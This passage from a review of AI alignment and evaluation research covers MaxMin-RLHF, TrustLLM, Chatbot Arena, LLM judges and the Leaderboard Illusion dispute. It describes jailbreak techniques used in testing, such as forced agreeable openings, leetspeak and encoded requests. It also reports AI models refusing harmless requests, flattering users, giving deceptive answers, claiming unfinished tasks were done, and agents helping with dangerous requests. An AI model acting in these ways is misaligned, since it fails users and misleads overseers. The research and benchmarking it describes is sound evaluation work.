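| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |
| One reward, 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
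| One reward, 2:1 | 57.8% / 44.0% | 55.6% / 51.7% | 55.6% / 48.9% |
| One reward, 6:1 | 54.8% / 48.0% | 52.1% / 49.4% | 58.1% / 46.7% |
| One reward, 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

At a 10:1 ratio of majority to minority, ordinary RLHF left all three minorities with a model they liked less than the original. The evidence that MaxMin-RLHF fixes this is weaker. The paper describes clustering 60 training users, split evenly between two groups, and reports one MaxMin-RLHF result per pair, apparently from that even split. If so, the fair comparison is with the 1:1 row, where MaxMin-RLHF leads by 8 points on PhD-level answers and by 1 to 3 points elsewhere. With only 50 evaluation prompts, chance can easily move a win rate by 7 points.

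Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the GPT-2 experiment with small minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority poorly unless it made up about 20% of the raters. A reward model for 1% of the raters is trained only on their comparisons, which are too few to estimate their preferences accurately, so MaxMin-RLHF optimizes for the wrong preferences.

Their remedy is a reward model with one part shared by all groups, trained on everyone's comparisons, and a small separate part for each group. In a movie-review test where both groups liked brevity, this raised the score of a 1% minority from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 for training on the true rewards. In a test on school mathematics, it helped minorities of up to 10% but did worse than MaxMin-RLHF at 15% and 20%.

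### How much power a small group gets

Max-min ignores group size, which gives even a tiny group what looks a lot like a veto. In the worked example, averaging would switch to B once group 2 passed a third of the raters, whereas max-min would pick B even if group 2 were one rater in a thousand.

The max-min rule favors a group only while that group is the worst off. If B were worth −0.5 to group 1, max-min would keep A. But the rule can be wasteful. If A were worth 0.5 to a tiny group and B were worth 0.6, max-min would pick B, and everyone else would lose 0.4 each so that a few people could gain 0.1 each.

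*Projection Optimization* (2025) describes a family of rules for combining rewards, with max-min at one end, so a developer could give the worst-off group extra weight without ignoring everyone else. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, ordinary RLHF on pooled labels also optimizes a rule for combining preferences, but implicitly, and methods such as MaxMin-RLHF make the choice more explicit.

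A more practical worry is that raters may lie. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that under MaxMin-RLHF a rater can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences. In the example, group 1 could get A back by pretending that B was worth −1 to them.

Going back to averages wouldn't solve this. Kleine Buening and colleagues also found that if a method maximizes total welfare, one dishonest rater could, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad. But with k raters, no method that is completely proof against lying can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible welfare. The researchers propose using the median of the raters' rewards, which comes close to removing the incentive to lie under some extra assumptions.

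### Finding the groups

In the Tulu2-7B test, the clustering sorted every simulated rater correctly within four rounds. This was a favorable case, because GPT-4 simulated each rater by following one of two opposite instructions, and the researchers knew there were two groups. Real raters may give very few comparisons each. Gölz and colleagues note that if raters are unlabeled and may give only one comparison each, they cannot be clustered.

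Demographic labels are a poor guide to an individual's judgments. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. People of the same gender, ethnicity or political leaning agreed only weakly on which answers were toxic, with agreement scores between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

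Clustering people by their choices avoids that problem, but Wu and Bodhwani (2026) caution in their survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, that a cluster can predict choices well without matching any real community. A developer who raises the reward for "cluster 2" therefore can't assume that this has helped a particular group, such as a religious minority.

Nash learning from human feedback, which Gölz and colleagues analyze, does not require groups. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in pairwise votes. They judge methods by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves. With one comparison per person, every method has some distortion in the worst case, and Nash learning has the least possible. When people's choices closely follow their utilities, ordinary RLHF's worst case is at least about twice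 as bad, and it becomes far worse if the model has to stay close to a reference model.

This is a more damaging criticism of RLHF than the one in the MaxMin-RLHF paper, because it means RLHF can fail even at pleasing people on average. But Nash learning's guarantee covers only the population as a whole, so the model could still serve a minority badly.

### Giving different people different answers

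Much of the conflict disappears if a system knows who is asking. In the worked example, it could give A to group 1 and B to group 2. The groups would then get values of 1.0 and 0.8, which no shared answer can match. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents an algorithm that tailors answers to groups, which may overlap, with a distortion guarantee for each group. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

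The drawback is that the system needs information about which groups each user belongs to, both in training and in use. This makes finding the groups even more important, and companies have to hold the information.

Wu and Bodhwani use "pluralistic alignment" for work that treats disagreement as something a model should represent. They distinguish three aims:

- Overton pluralism: presenting the range of views that people hold on a question
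- steerable pluralism: faithfully following a stated perspective or value
- distributional pluralism: giving each answer as often as people in a chosen population would

MaxMin-RLHF instead aims to do better by the worst-off group, but Wu and Bodhwani warn that this doesn't necessarily preserve disagreement. Someone who receives the compromise answer B would never learn that most people prefer A. Matching the overall population can also mislead. If 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group favor a policy, a model that gets the two groups backwards will still match the overall 50%.

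All of these methods need varied answers, because raters can't choose an answer that no model produces. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that the responses of 21 language models all matched the same 41% of human preferences.

### Satisfied raters and safe models

A model trained to weigh its raters' preferences fairly can still be dangerous. Max-min raises the reward of the worst-off group whatever that group wants, so if a few raters wanted instructions for making a weapon, it would favor them. Raters can also misjudge what is good for them. *RLHS* (2025) warns that RLHF can encourage deceptive or inaccurate answers, because people reward what pleases them at the time. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) calls RLHF and its variants "woefully insufficient" for AI safety. Weighting raters more fairly doesn't fix these problems,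 so a developer would still need limits that no group's preferences could override.

People disagree about what is harmful, so whose judgments count can affect how safe a model is. Ali and colleagues found that men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. When they fine-tuned models on the toxicity ratings, keeping every rater's judgment reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote, which can erase a warning that only some raters gave.

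Some of that benefit may come from having more data. The raters gave 5,475 toxicity ratings for 1,761 prompt-and-answer pairs, so a majority vote leaves about a third as many labels to train on. The experiment also covered only prompts about gender, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters. It is still more direct evidence of a link to safety than anything in the MaxMin-RLHF paper, whose simulated raters disagreed about length, tone and difficulty, but not about harm.

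## TrustLLM, a benchmark of trustworthiness

Microsoft Research lists Lichao Sun's project at Lehigh University under the benchmarks theme. Among other things, the project aimed to measure whether the limits developers set on a model hold, and whether they also stop the model from answering ordinary questions. Sun planned to review the literature, define what makes a language model trustworthy, and build a benchmark, a public leaderboard and an automated testing platform based on that definition.

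Huang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested 16 language models on about 30 datasets in *TrustLLM*. The paper has about 70 authors, including four people at Microsoft, as well as Kai Shu and Furong Huang, who led AFMR projects of their own. In the conference version, *Position: TrustLLM*, Sun and lead author Yue Huang credit an AFMR award.

### Eight dimensions, six of them tested

The researchers reviewed about 500 papers and settled on eight dimensions of trustworthiness.

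| Dimension | Meaning | What the benchmark tests |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Accurate information | Wrong answers, hallucination, false premises, sycophancy (adjusting answers to please the user) |
| Safety | Safe and healthy conversation | Jailbreaks, misuse, toxicity, refusal of harmless requests |
| Fairness | Impartial treatment | Stereotypes, disparagement, taking sides on matters of opinion |
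| Robustness | Steady performance in varying conditions | Noisy input, unfamiliar material |
| Privacy | Protection of people's autonomy, identity and dignity | Handling of private information, leaks of training data |
| Machine ethics | Moral behavior by machines | Moral judgments, choices in dilemmas, emotional awareness |
| Transparency | Availability of information about a system and its outputs | Not tested |
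| Accountability | A duty to explain and justify conduct to an authority | Not tested |

Huang, Sun and colleagues left out the last two, transparency and accountability, because they are hard to benchmark. How much transparency people need depends on the situation and on why they want the information. Accountability depends largely on who takes responsibility when a system built by many people goes wrong, and a model's answers reveal little about that. Microsoft's summary of the project had promised a benchmark for all eight.

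### From prompt to score

The jailbreak test, part of the safety dimension, starts with a request that a model should refuse, such as how to counterfeit money. The researchers disguise it with one of 13 known attacks. Some attacks tell the model to begin its reply with an agreeable sentence, some require an odd format such as leetspeak, which swaps letters for symbols, and some hide the request among innocent tasks. Each attack has 100 prompts, half about bad behavior and half asking for hurtful remarks.

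A classifier, a small language model that other researchers had trained to recognize refusals, then labels each reply as a refusal or not. The tested model's score is the share of its 1,300 replies labeled as refusals. GPT-4 scored 91.4%.

The scoring rule is crude because it counts every reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even though Huang, Sun and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attempt to get an on-topic response. One of the attacks encodes the request, and the researchers noticed that most models had trouble reading encoded text. A model that replied with nonsense would therefore lose as many points as one that gave working instructions.

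One of the truthfulness tests measures whether a model corrects a user's mistake. In a typical prompt, the user states that the Atlantic is the largest ocean, "as we know", and asks how deep it is. The researchers wrote a few dozen such items by hand and used GPT-4 to generate more, for a total of 209. GPT-4, given the false claim, then graded each reply on whether it corrected that claim. A model's score is the share of items it corrected.

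GPT-4 also came first on this test, with 81.3%. The largest Llama 2 model and WizardLM both scored 79.4%, a difference of four items out of 209. That is too little to mean much, particularly since GPT-4 had the advantage of writing the items. It had to know that a claim was false to write an item about it, so the test mostly covers facts that GPT-4 knows.

### What the 2024 scores showed

All 16 models are now long out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest. The table shows how nine of the models scored on three tests. A high score is good in the first and last columns and bad in the middle one.

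| Model | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests refused | False premises corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (open) | 97.4% | 31.5% | 79.4% |
| Llama 2 13B (open) | 95.9% | 55.0% | 78.0% |
| ERNIE (proprietary) | 94.9% | 38.5% | 40.7% |
| GPT-4 (proprietary) | 91.4% | 8.5% | 81.3% |
| ChatGPT (proprietary) | 89.8% | 15.0% | 70.8% |
| WizardLM 13B (open) | 86.5% | 6.0% | 79.4% |
| Vicuna 33B (open) | 58.5% | 3.5% | 69.9% |
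| PaLM 2 (proprietary) | 48.6% | 37.7% | 27.3% |
| Baichuan 13B (open) | 25.0% | 19.0% | 44.0% |

The paper's main finding is that more capable models were generally more trustworthy. On many of the tests, models ranked in roughly the same order as on leaderboards of general ability. This is partly because some of the tests require ability. A model can't correct a false premise without knowing the fact, or reject a stereotype it doesn't recognize. Even GPT-4, the best at recognizing stereotypes, was only 65% accurate. There were exceptions, such as Vicuna 33B, which refused far fewer jailbreaks than the 78.1% refused by the smaller Vicuna 13B.

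Huang, Sun and colleagues also found that proprietary models generally did better than open ones, which worried them because anyone can download an open model and build it into a product. The evidence for this is limited, since only four of the 16 models were proprietary and Llama 2, which is open, beat them on many tests. PaLM 2 refused fewer jailbreaks than most of the open models, but the researchers tested it without Google's usual safety filters because the filters left many replies blank.

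### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the jailbreak test. TrustLLM therefore also penalizes models for refusing any of 200 prompts from XSTest, an existing collection of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Windows process or crush an empty soda can.

The Llama 2 models did worst. The 13B version refused more than half of these prompts and the 7B version refused 49%, although a passage in *Position: TrustLLM* gives the 7B figure as 57%. Huang, Sun and colleagues suggest that such models had learned to react to words like "kill" without working out what the user wanted. They propose training models to understand the intent behind a prompt.

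TrustLLM also concludes that models which refuse more harmless requests are better at resisting jailbreaks and misuse. That describes Llama 2 and ERNIE, but it poorly describes the full set of 16 models, where the correlation between the two refusal rates is only about 0.2 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). GPT-4 and WizardLM refused most jailbreaks and few harmless requests, while PaLM 2 and Mistral 7B did badly on both tests. Over-refusal looks more like a fault in how some developers trained their models than an unavoidable result of making a model safe.

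The conference version also overstates its results by calling most of the models "overly aligned". Seven of the 16 refused less than 10% of the harmless prompts, and two more refused 15%. The abstract says that "some" models are too cautious, which fits these numbers better.

### Automatic judges and public questions

Software produced nearly all of these scores. Huang, Sun and colleagues defend this by citing cost, and report that the refusal classifier agrees closely with human evaluators and with GPT-4. They used GPT-4 itself for harder judgments, which raises the wider problem of using language models as judges. The close agreement on refusals is believable, since most refusals in 2023 followed a formula. But detecting refusals accurately doesn't establish whether the remaining responses gave dangerous help.

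Public test questions are a more lasting problem. Of the 30 datasets in the paper's list, 25 already existed, and the team promised to release its own. Once questions are online, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may do well from memory. A developer could also train on the XSTest prompts and lower the refusal rate without making the model any better at judging new ones. The benchmark *TrustLDM* (2026) criticizes TrustLLM and similar tests for this reason, describing fixed questions as highly susceptible to leaks and leaderboard manipulation.

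Other AFMR grantees were working on the same problem. Microsoft Research's theme page lists a project by Diyi Yang at Stanford on generating tests as needed, and one by Dongkuan Xu at North Carolina State University on generating trustworthiness tests for particular fields, such as health care and finance.

### Fresh questions for each test

Much of the TrustLLM team, including Yue Huang and Sun, used this approach in its next benchmark, TrustGen. In *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue that repeating large fixed evaluations for every new model is impractical. Their system has three parts. The first gathers source material, for instance with an AI agent that browses the web. The second turns the material into test questions, and the third varies the wording so that a score depends less on one phrasing. The team also released the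 software as a toolkit, which Wang, Ye and colleagues describe in *TRUSTEVAL*.

For the over-refusal test, a language model lists words associated with an unsafe topic and then writes harmless questions containing them, such as one about killing weeds. A language model sorts each answer into full refusal, partial refusal or compliance, so an answer that helps with only half of a request no longer has to count as full refusal or compliance.

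Most of the models tested, mainly from 2024, fully refused less than 5% of the harmless questions, and fully or partially refused less than 10%. Anthropic's Claude models refused more. Huang, Gao and colleagues call the low refusal rates significant progress since TrustLLM. They are probably right, given how often Llama 2 refused, but the questions and the judge had both changed, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

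Fresh questions are harder to memorize, but their main drawback is that two scores from different months may come from tests of different difficulty. The method also depends even more on language models, which now write most of the questions and judge many of the answers. If the model that writes the questions has a blind spot, the test will probably have it too.

### One word for many things

Huang, Sun and colleagues define a trustworthy model as one that appropriately reflects characteristics such as the eight dimensions. This definition amounts to a list, with no guidance on what to do when its items conflict, such as how to weigh leaked email addresses against a better record on stereotypes.

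Scores can be hard to interpret even within one dimension. The toxicity test measures how rude a model's replies are only when a jailbreak has succeeded in getting a hurtful remark. About 70% of the jailbreaks worked on Baichuan 13B, yet it had the second-lowest average toxicity of the 16 models. Only 15% worked on GPT-4, which had the highest. The researchers blame toxic training data for high scores like GPT-4's, but GPT-4 may simply have been better at writing the insults the prompts asked for when a jailbreak worked.

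The 2024 paper ranked the models separately on each test, which largely avoided the problem of combining the results. It also acknowledged that the field still needed measures of overall trustworthiness and a better understanding of how the dimensions affect one another. But in the 2025 paper, Huang, Gao and colleagues averaged seven dimensions, the six from TrustLLM plus "advanced AI risk", into a single score out of 100.

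Models with similar average scores can differ widely on individual dimensions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 78.6 and Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, averaged 76.9, but the Claude models refused jailbreaks more than 90% of the time and Mixtral only about 60%. The averages also depend on which dimensions are included. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is four points behind GPT-4o overall, but the two are almost level when advanced AI risk is excluded.

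The table also seems to contain an error. For 16 of the 19 language models, the fairness and privacy scores are identical to two decimal places, which suggests someone copied one column into the other. The averages include both columns, so small differences between models in the table don't mean much.

Huang, Gao and colleagues report that the gap between open and proprietary models had narrowed, and that Llama 3.1 70B scored within a quarter of a point of GPT-4o. They caution that a high score doesn't make a model trustworthy in every context. The separate scores are more useful than the average for choosing a model, because a hospital may care most about privacy and hallucination, while a company with a public chatbot may care more about jailbreaks.

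### Testing newer models

The 2026 conference version, *TrustGen*, covers 39 models, including some that generate images and some that interpret them, and divides trustworthiness into more than 25 finer categories. It finds that leading models do well overall but have significant weaknesses in hallucination, fairness and privacy. TrustGen can use new questions in each round of testing, but its published scores still become outdated as quickly as TrustLLM's did.

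TrustLLM and other earlier benchmarks were designed for language models that write text from beginning to end, as most do. Diffusion language models instead start with a rough or masked passage and refine it in several steps, so those benchmarks could miss risks that come from this process. *TrustLDM* is a benchmark built for these models.

Some of TrustLLM's limits would remain even with new questions. TrustLLM tested models only in English, and it warns that this may have been unfair to Chinese models such as ERNIE. It also cites research in which translating unsafe requests into less common languages got past GPT-4's safeguards. In addition, a benchmark only samples a model's behavior, so it can't prove how the model will behave in the worst case. Methods for proving worst-case behavior exist for some neural networks, but in 2024 the largest networks they had handled were far smaller than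 a language model.

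## Chatbot Arena, a ranking of models by human votes

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. Visitors ask their own questions, whereas TrustLLM uses a fixed set. It began at the University of California, Berkeley, where Ion Stoica led an AFMR project that Microsoft Research lists under the benchmarks theme.

Stoica's proposal was mainly about automatic evaluation. The team planned to use a strong model such as GPT-4 to judge answers to open-ended questions, and to build a benchmark from controlled and crowdsourced experiments. Microsoft lists two papers under the project. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tests how well language models judge answers, and *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the voting site in detail.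 Both thank Microsoft among many other sponsors, but neither names AFMR.

Open-ended questions are hard to grade because they have no answer key. One item in MT-Bench, the team's set of 80 two-part questions, asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. A simple program can check the first letter of each sentence, but it can't judge whether the post is good.

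### From votes to scores

A visitor to the Arena types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for either answer, calling it a tie or rejecting both as bad. Only after the vote does the site reveal which models wrote the answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that this stops people from judging a model by its reputation.

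The Arena ranks models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, because counting wins would favor models that happened to face weak opponents. Developers fit scores the same way when they train a reward model, except that in the Arena each language model gets one score for all its answers. Chiang and colleagues gave a vote less weight the more likely the site was to draw that pair of models, so that frequent pairings would not dominate the result.

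The leaderboard shows these scores on a scale familiar from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

P(model A beats model B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(S_A − S_B)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, leaving ties aside, since 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 0.64.

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
|---|---|
| 17 | 52% |
| 50 | 57% |
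| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

As with reward models, only the differences between scores are meaningful, so the ranking can't show whether the models are good in absolute terms. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber* argues that voters have become more demanding. If their standards have risen equally for every model, the scores won't show it.

Giving each model a single score also assumes that its strengths carry over from one opponent to the next. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if no one has compared A and C directly. The prediction can be wrong when models are good at different things.

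Arena scores also depend on what visitors ask. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama 2 70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but 53.3% on movie recommendations. On the Arena's scale, those would be leads of nearly 600 points and about 23 points. The samples are small, but the gap between the models would clearly have been different if most visitors had asked about programming rather than movies.

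### Who votes, and how carefully

By January 2024 the Arena had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models. The prompts were varied, with the largest of 600 topic clusters making up only 1% of them. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most people voted after a single exchange, and about 77% of conversations were in English. Chiang and colleagues expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers, who may not want the same things from a model as a nurse or an accountant.

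To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues had Berkeley graduate students judge a sample of the comparisons without knowing which model wrote which answer. The students spent three to five minutes on each comparison and looked up facts. They agreed with the crowd 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. The researchers attribute most of the gap to users making mistakes or overlooking factual errors.

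Those errors made a weak model look better than it was. Users preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama 2 13B in 81.2% of the sampled comparisons, while the two experts preferred it in 89.4% and 86.9%. The users' votes correspond to a lead of about 250 points, compared with 330 to 370 for the experts. Users still preferred the better model by a wide margin, but between two closely matched models, a preference for confident mistakes could decide which ranks higher.

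The team also tested a way to detect people who vote carelessly or try to manipulate the scores. It flags users whose votes differ too much from earlier votes on the same pairs of models. In a trial with 25 normal users and 25 abnormal ones, who had entered things like "hi" a hundred times, the stricter setting flagged 13 abnormal users and one normal user. Chiang and colleagues call the method effective, but that seems too generous because it missed the other 12 abnormal users.

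### A language model as judge

Human votes are slow and expensive to collect. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested whether a language model could stand in for the voters, in three ways:

- comparing two answers and choosing the better one, or declaring a tie
- giving a single answer a score out of 10
- grading with a reference answer to hand, which is useful for mathematics

Six models answered the MT-Bench questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on the answers. When both judges chose a winner, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. This is the paper's best-known result, but it leaves out about a third of the comparisons. With ties and inconsistent verdicts included, the figures fall to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for random choice.

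So GPT-4 predicted a person's preference about as well as another person did. Its agreement with people rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

The judges also favored some answers for reasons that had little to do with quality. To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to get two similar answers, then asked each judge to compare them in both orders. To test for length bias, they padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list that the answer already contained. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version.

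| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favored whichever came first | Preferred the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 8.7% |

A simple remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to determine whether judges favor their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than human judges did, and Claude v1 gave itself one about 25% higher, but both also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favor itself.

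A more serious problem is that a judge can get facts wrong. In 20 trials on mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer 14 times, including on problems it could solve when asked directly. The failures fell to three when GPT-4 first wrote its own solution and was then shown that solution as a reference. This helps only when the judge can solve the problem. On *JudgeBench* (2024), a test built for judges, GPT-4o scored 56.57% overall, even though it was instructed to write its own answer first. Picking at random between two responses would score about 50%.

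GPT-4o is long out of date, and current judges should do better on the same questions. But a judge's agreement with human voters doesn't prove it is accurate, because both can favor the same wrong answer when it is well presented.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by the Arena's scores. That gave companies a reason to pursue high scores for their own sake, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that some models might be too closely fitted to the site's format and popular subjects.

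In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused the Arena of favoring a few large companies. They examined records of about 2 million votes on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard and therefore an interest in the outcome, as the paper acknowledges.

Singh and colleagues objected mainly to private testing, in which a company could enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see how each one scored, and publish only the best. They identified 27 such versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, plus 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding. They found ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

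Every score is partly luck because it comes from a limited number of votes, so the highest of several scores is likely to be inflated by luck. Bradley–Terry scores are reliable only if they are based on a fair sample of results, and a company that hides its worse results makes the sample unfair.

How much this helps is disputed. From simulations, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 versions in another. They also ran a small test on the Arena. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

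The paper makes three other criticisms:

- **Data.** Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had received 29.7% between them. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of comparisons.
- **Training on the test.** Increasing the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. It did little for other tasks.
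- **Silent removal.** The site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Old and new models may then share too few opponents for a sound comparison.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the simulation used an arbitrary figure for how much the versions varied. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking toward zero as new votes came in after release. It also noted that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped.

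The overlap doesn't refute the criticism, because choosing the best score exploits this kind of noise. But a rough calculation supports Arena on the size of the effect. Each of Cohere's scores had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If Meta had entered 27 identical models with the same margin, luck alone would have put the best one about 20 points too high at first, equivalent to about 3 percentage points in votes. A larger gain would have to come from real differences between the versions. Arena regards that as a benefit, since the company then releases the version people like best. Singh and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment suggests that the company may instead release the version best suited to the Arena.

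Arena also objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with a language model as judge, so the experiment could not show what would happen with human voters. The objection is fair, although Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings. The two sides nearly agree on the share of data going to open models. Arena gave 40.9%, while Singh and colleagues' figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%.

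The dispute about access is harder to settle from outside. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed. But it promised to state that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier policy had not made this clear. It also agreed to mark retired models. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, Arena would label the score provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. It did not agree to publish every private score, the change Singh and colleagues wanted most. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, as presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, still alleges undisclosed private testing in its abstract and still gives the count of 27 versions.

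### The Arena as a company

The research project became a company in 2025 and is now called Arena. That September it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI laboratories and other businesses detailed analyses of model performance based on users' feedback. Constantin reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) that the service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, and that users had submitted more than 10 million comparisons. According to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026), investors valued the company at $1.7 billion in January 2026 and $3.1 billion in October.

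Laboratories use the Arena as a public scoreboard and as a paid source of information about what users like. Arena therefore has a conflict of interest, because it earns money from companies whose models it ranks. That doesn't show that it favors its customers, but it makes the unpublished parts of its procedure more important than they were when students ran the site.

Arena has also started to measure things other than preference. Alongside its October funding, it released an alignment ranking, which IT之家 described in the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The ranking covers whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or claim to have finished tasks they haven't. In the first results, several OpenAI models were near the top and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

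In December, Arena added a safety ranking for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. According to 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), another Chinese report, Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, covering cyberattacks, scams and invasions of privacy. It gave each request five times to 15 models with downloadable weights, in a sandbox cut off from the internet, and had other models judge whether the agent had actually helped with the request.

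The agents complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. MiniMax's model complied with 68.3% of the requests at least once in five tries. If it had been equally likely to refuse every request, that figure would have been about 95%, so it must have refused some requests much more reliably than others. Agents that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that first replied in words. The test did not cover closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, which Arena plans to test next.

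### What voters like and what is safe

Microsoft filed Stoica's project under the goal of aligning AI with human goals, values and preferences. The original Arena fits the "preferences" part of that goal well. But Zheng and colleagues write that their paper "largely neglects safety", and Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured helpfulness and overlooked safety. Going by their stated aims, both papers are about evaluating usefulness rather than safety.

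A high score could even be slight evidence that a model is less safe, because the person who asks for something dangerous also casts the vote and will probably prefer the model that helps. Flattery may also win votes, since people who like being told they are right have no particular reason to vote against it. None of these studies measured flattery directly, but they found that voters sometimes missed factual errors that experts caught. A user is likely to miss the error in an answer that agrees with the user's own mistake.

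Bias in the votes can mislead a buyer who relies on the ranking. It becomes a safety problem when developers train models to win those votes, because the bias then changes how the model behaves with every user.

For its agent safety ranking, Arena kept the users' prompts but replaced their votes with a judgment of whether the agent did harm. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes another safety ranking that doesn't use votes. The ranking combines four public tests with a private company's test of whether refusals withstand common attacks, and also measures whether models still answer harmless questions.

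The better argument for the Arena is that it opened evaluation to people outside the laboratories. Anyone could ask the leading models questions for free, and developers could not know the questions in advance. The Berkeley team also released large sets of votes and conversations. Singh and colleagues relied heavily on such records to audit the leaderboard, and outsiders cannot audit a company's private test in this way. The 735 requests in the agent ranking came from real users, who may think of misuses that a safety team would not.

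## Predicting where a model will fail

TrustLLM's scores and Chatbot Arena's rankings summarize a model's performance over many tasks. They are little help to a user who wants to know whether the model will get one particular task right. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but no one can tell from that figure which problems it would miss.

José Hernández-Orallo's AFMR project at the Universitat Politècnica de València worked on predicting where a model will fail. According to Microsoft Research's summary, the team would measure the validity of a model's output for each task, before and after the model ran, and compare the results with what people expected. Validity included accuracy, originality, fairness and freedom from toxic content.

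The team also proposed using smaller models to predict when larger ones would fail. This is a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors.

Microsoft lists no papers under the project. The work that best matches the plan is ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Hernández-Orallo is the paper's corresponding author, and *Nature* published it in 2026. The acknowledgements list AFMR among several funders but don't specify which AFMR grant supported the paper. Microsoft Research's article about the method, *ADeLe*, also credits the program.

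### Rating what a task demands

ADeLe rates each task on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high).

| Group | Number of scales | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities | 11 | Logical reasoning, finding relevant information, understanding other minds |
| Knowledge | 5 | Natural sciences, applied sciences, everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty | 2 | How unusual the task is, how long it would take a person |

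A separate number gives the chance that a random guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

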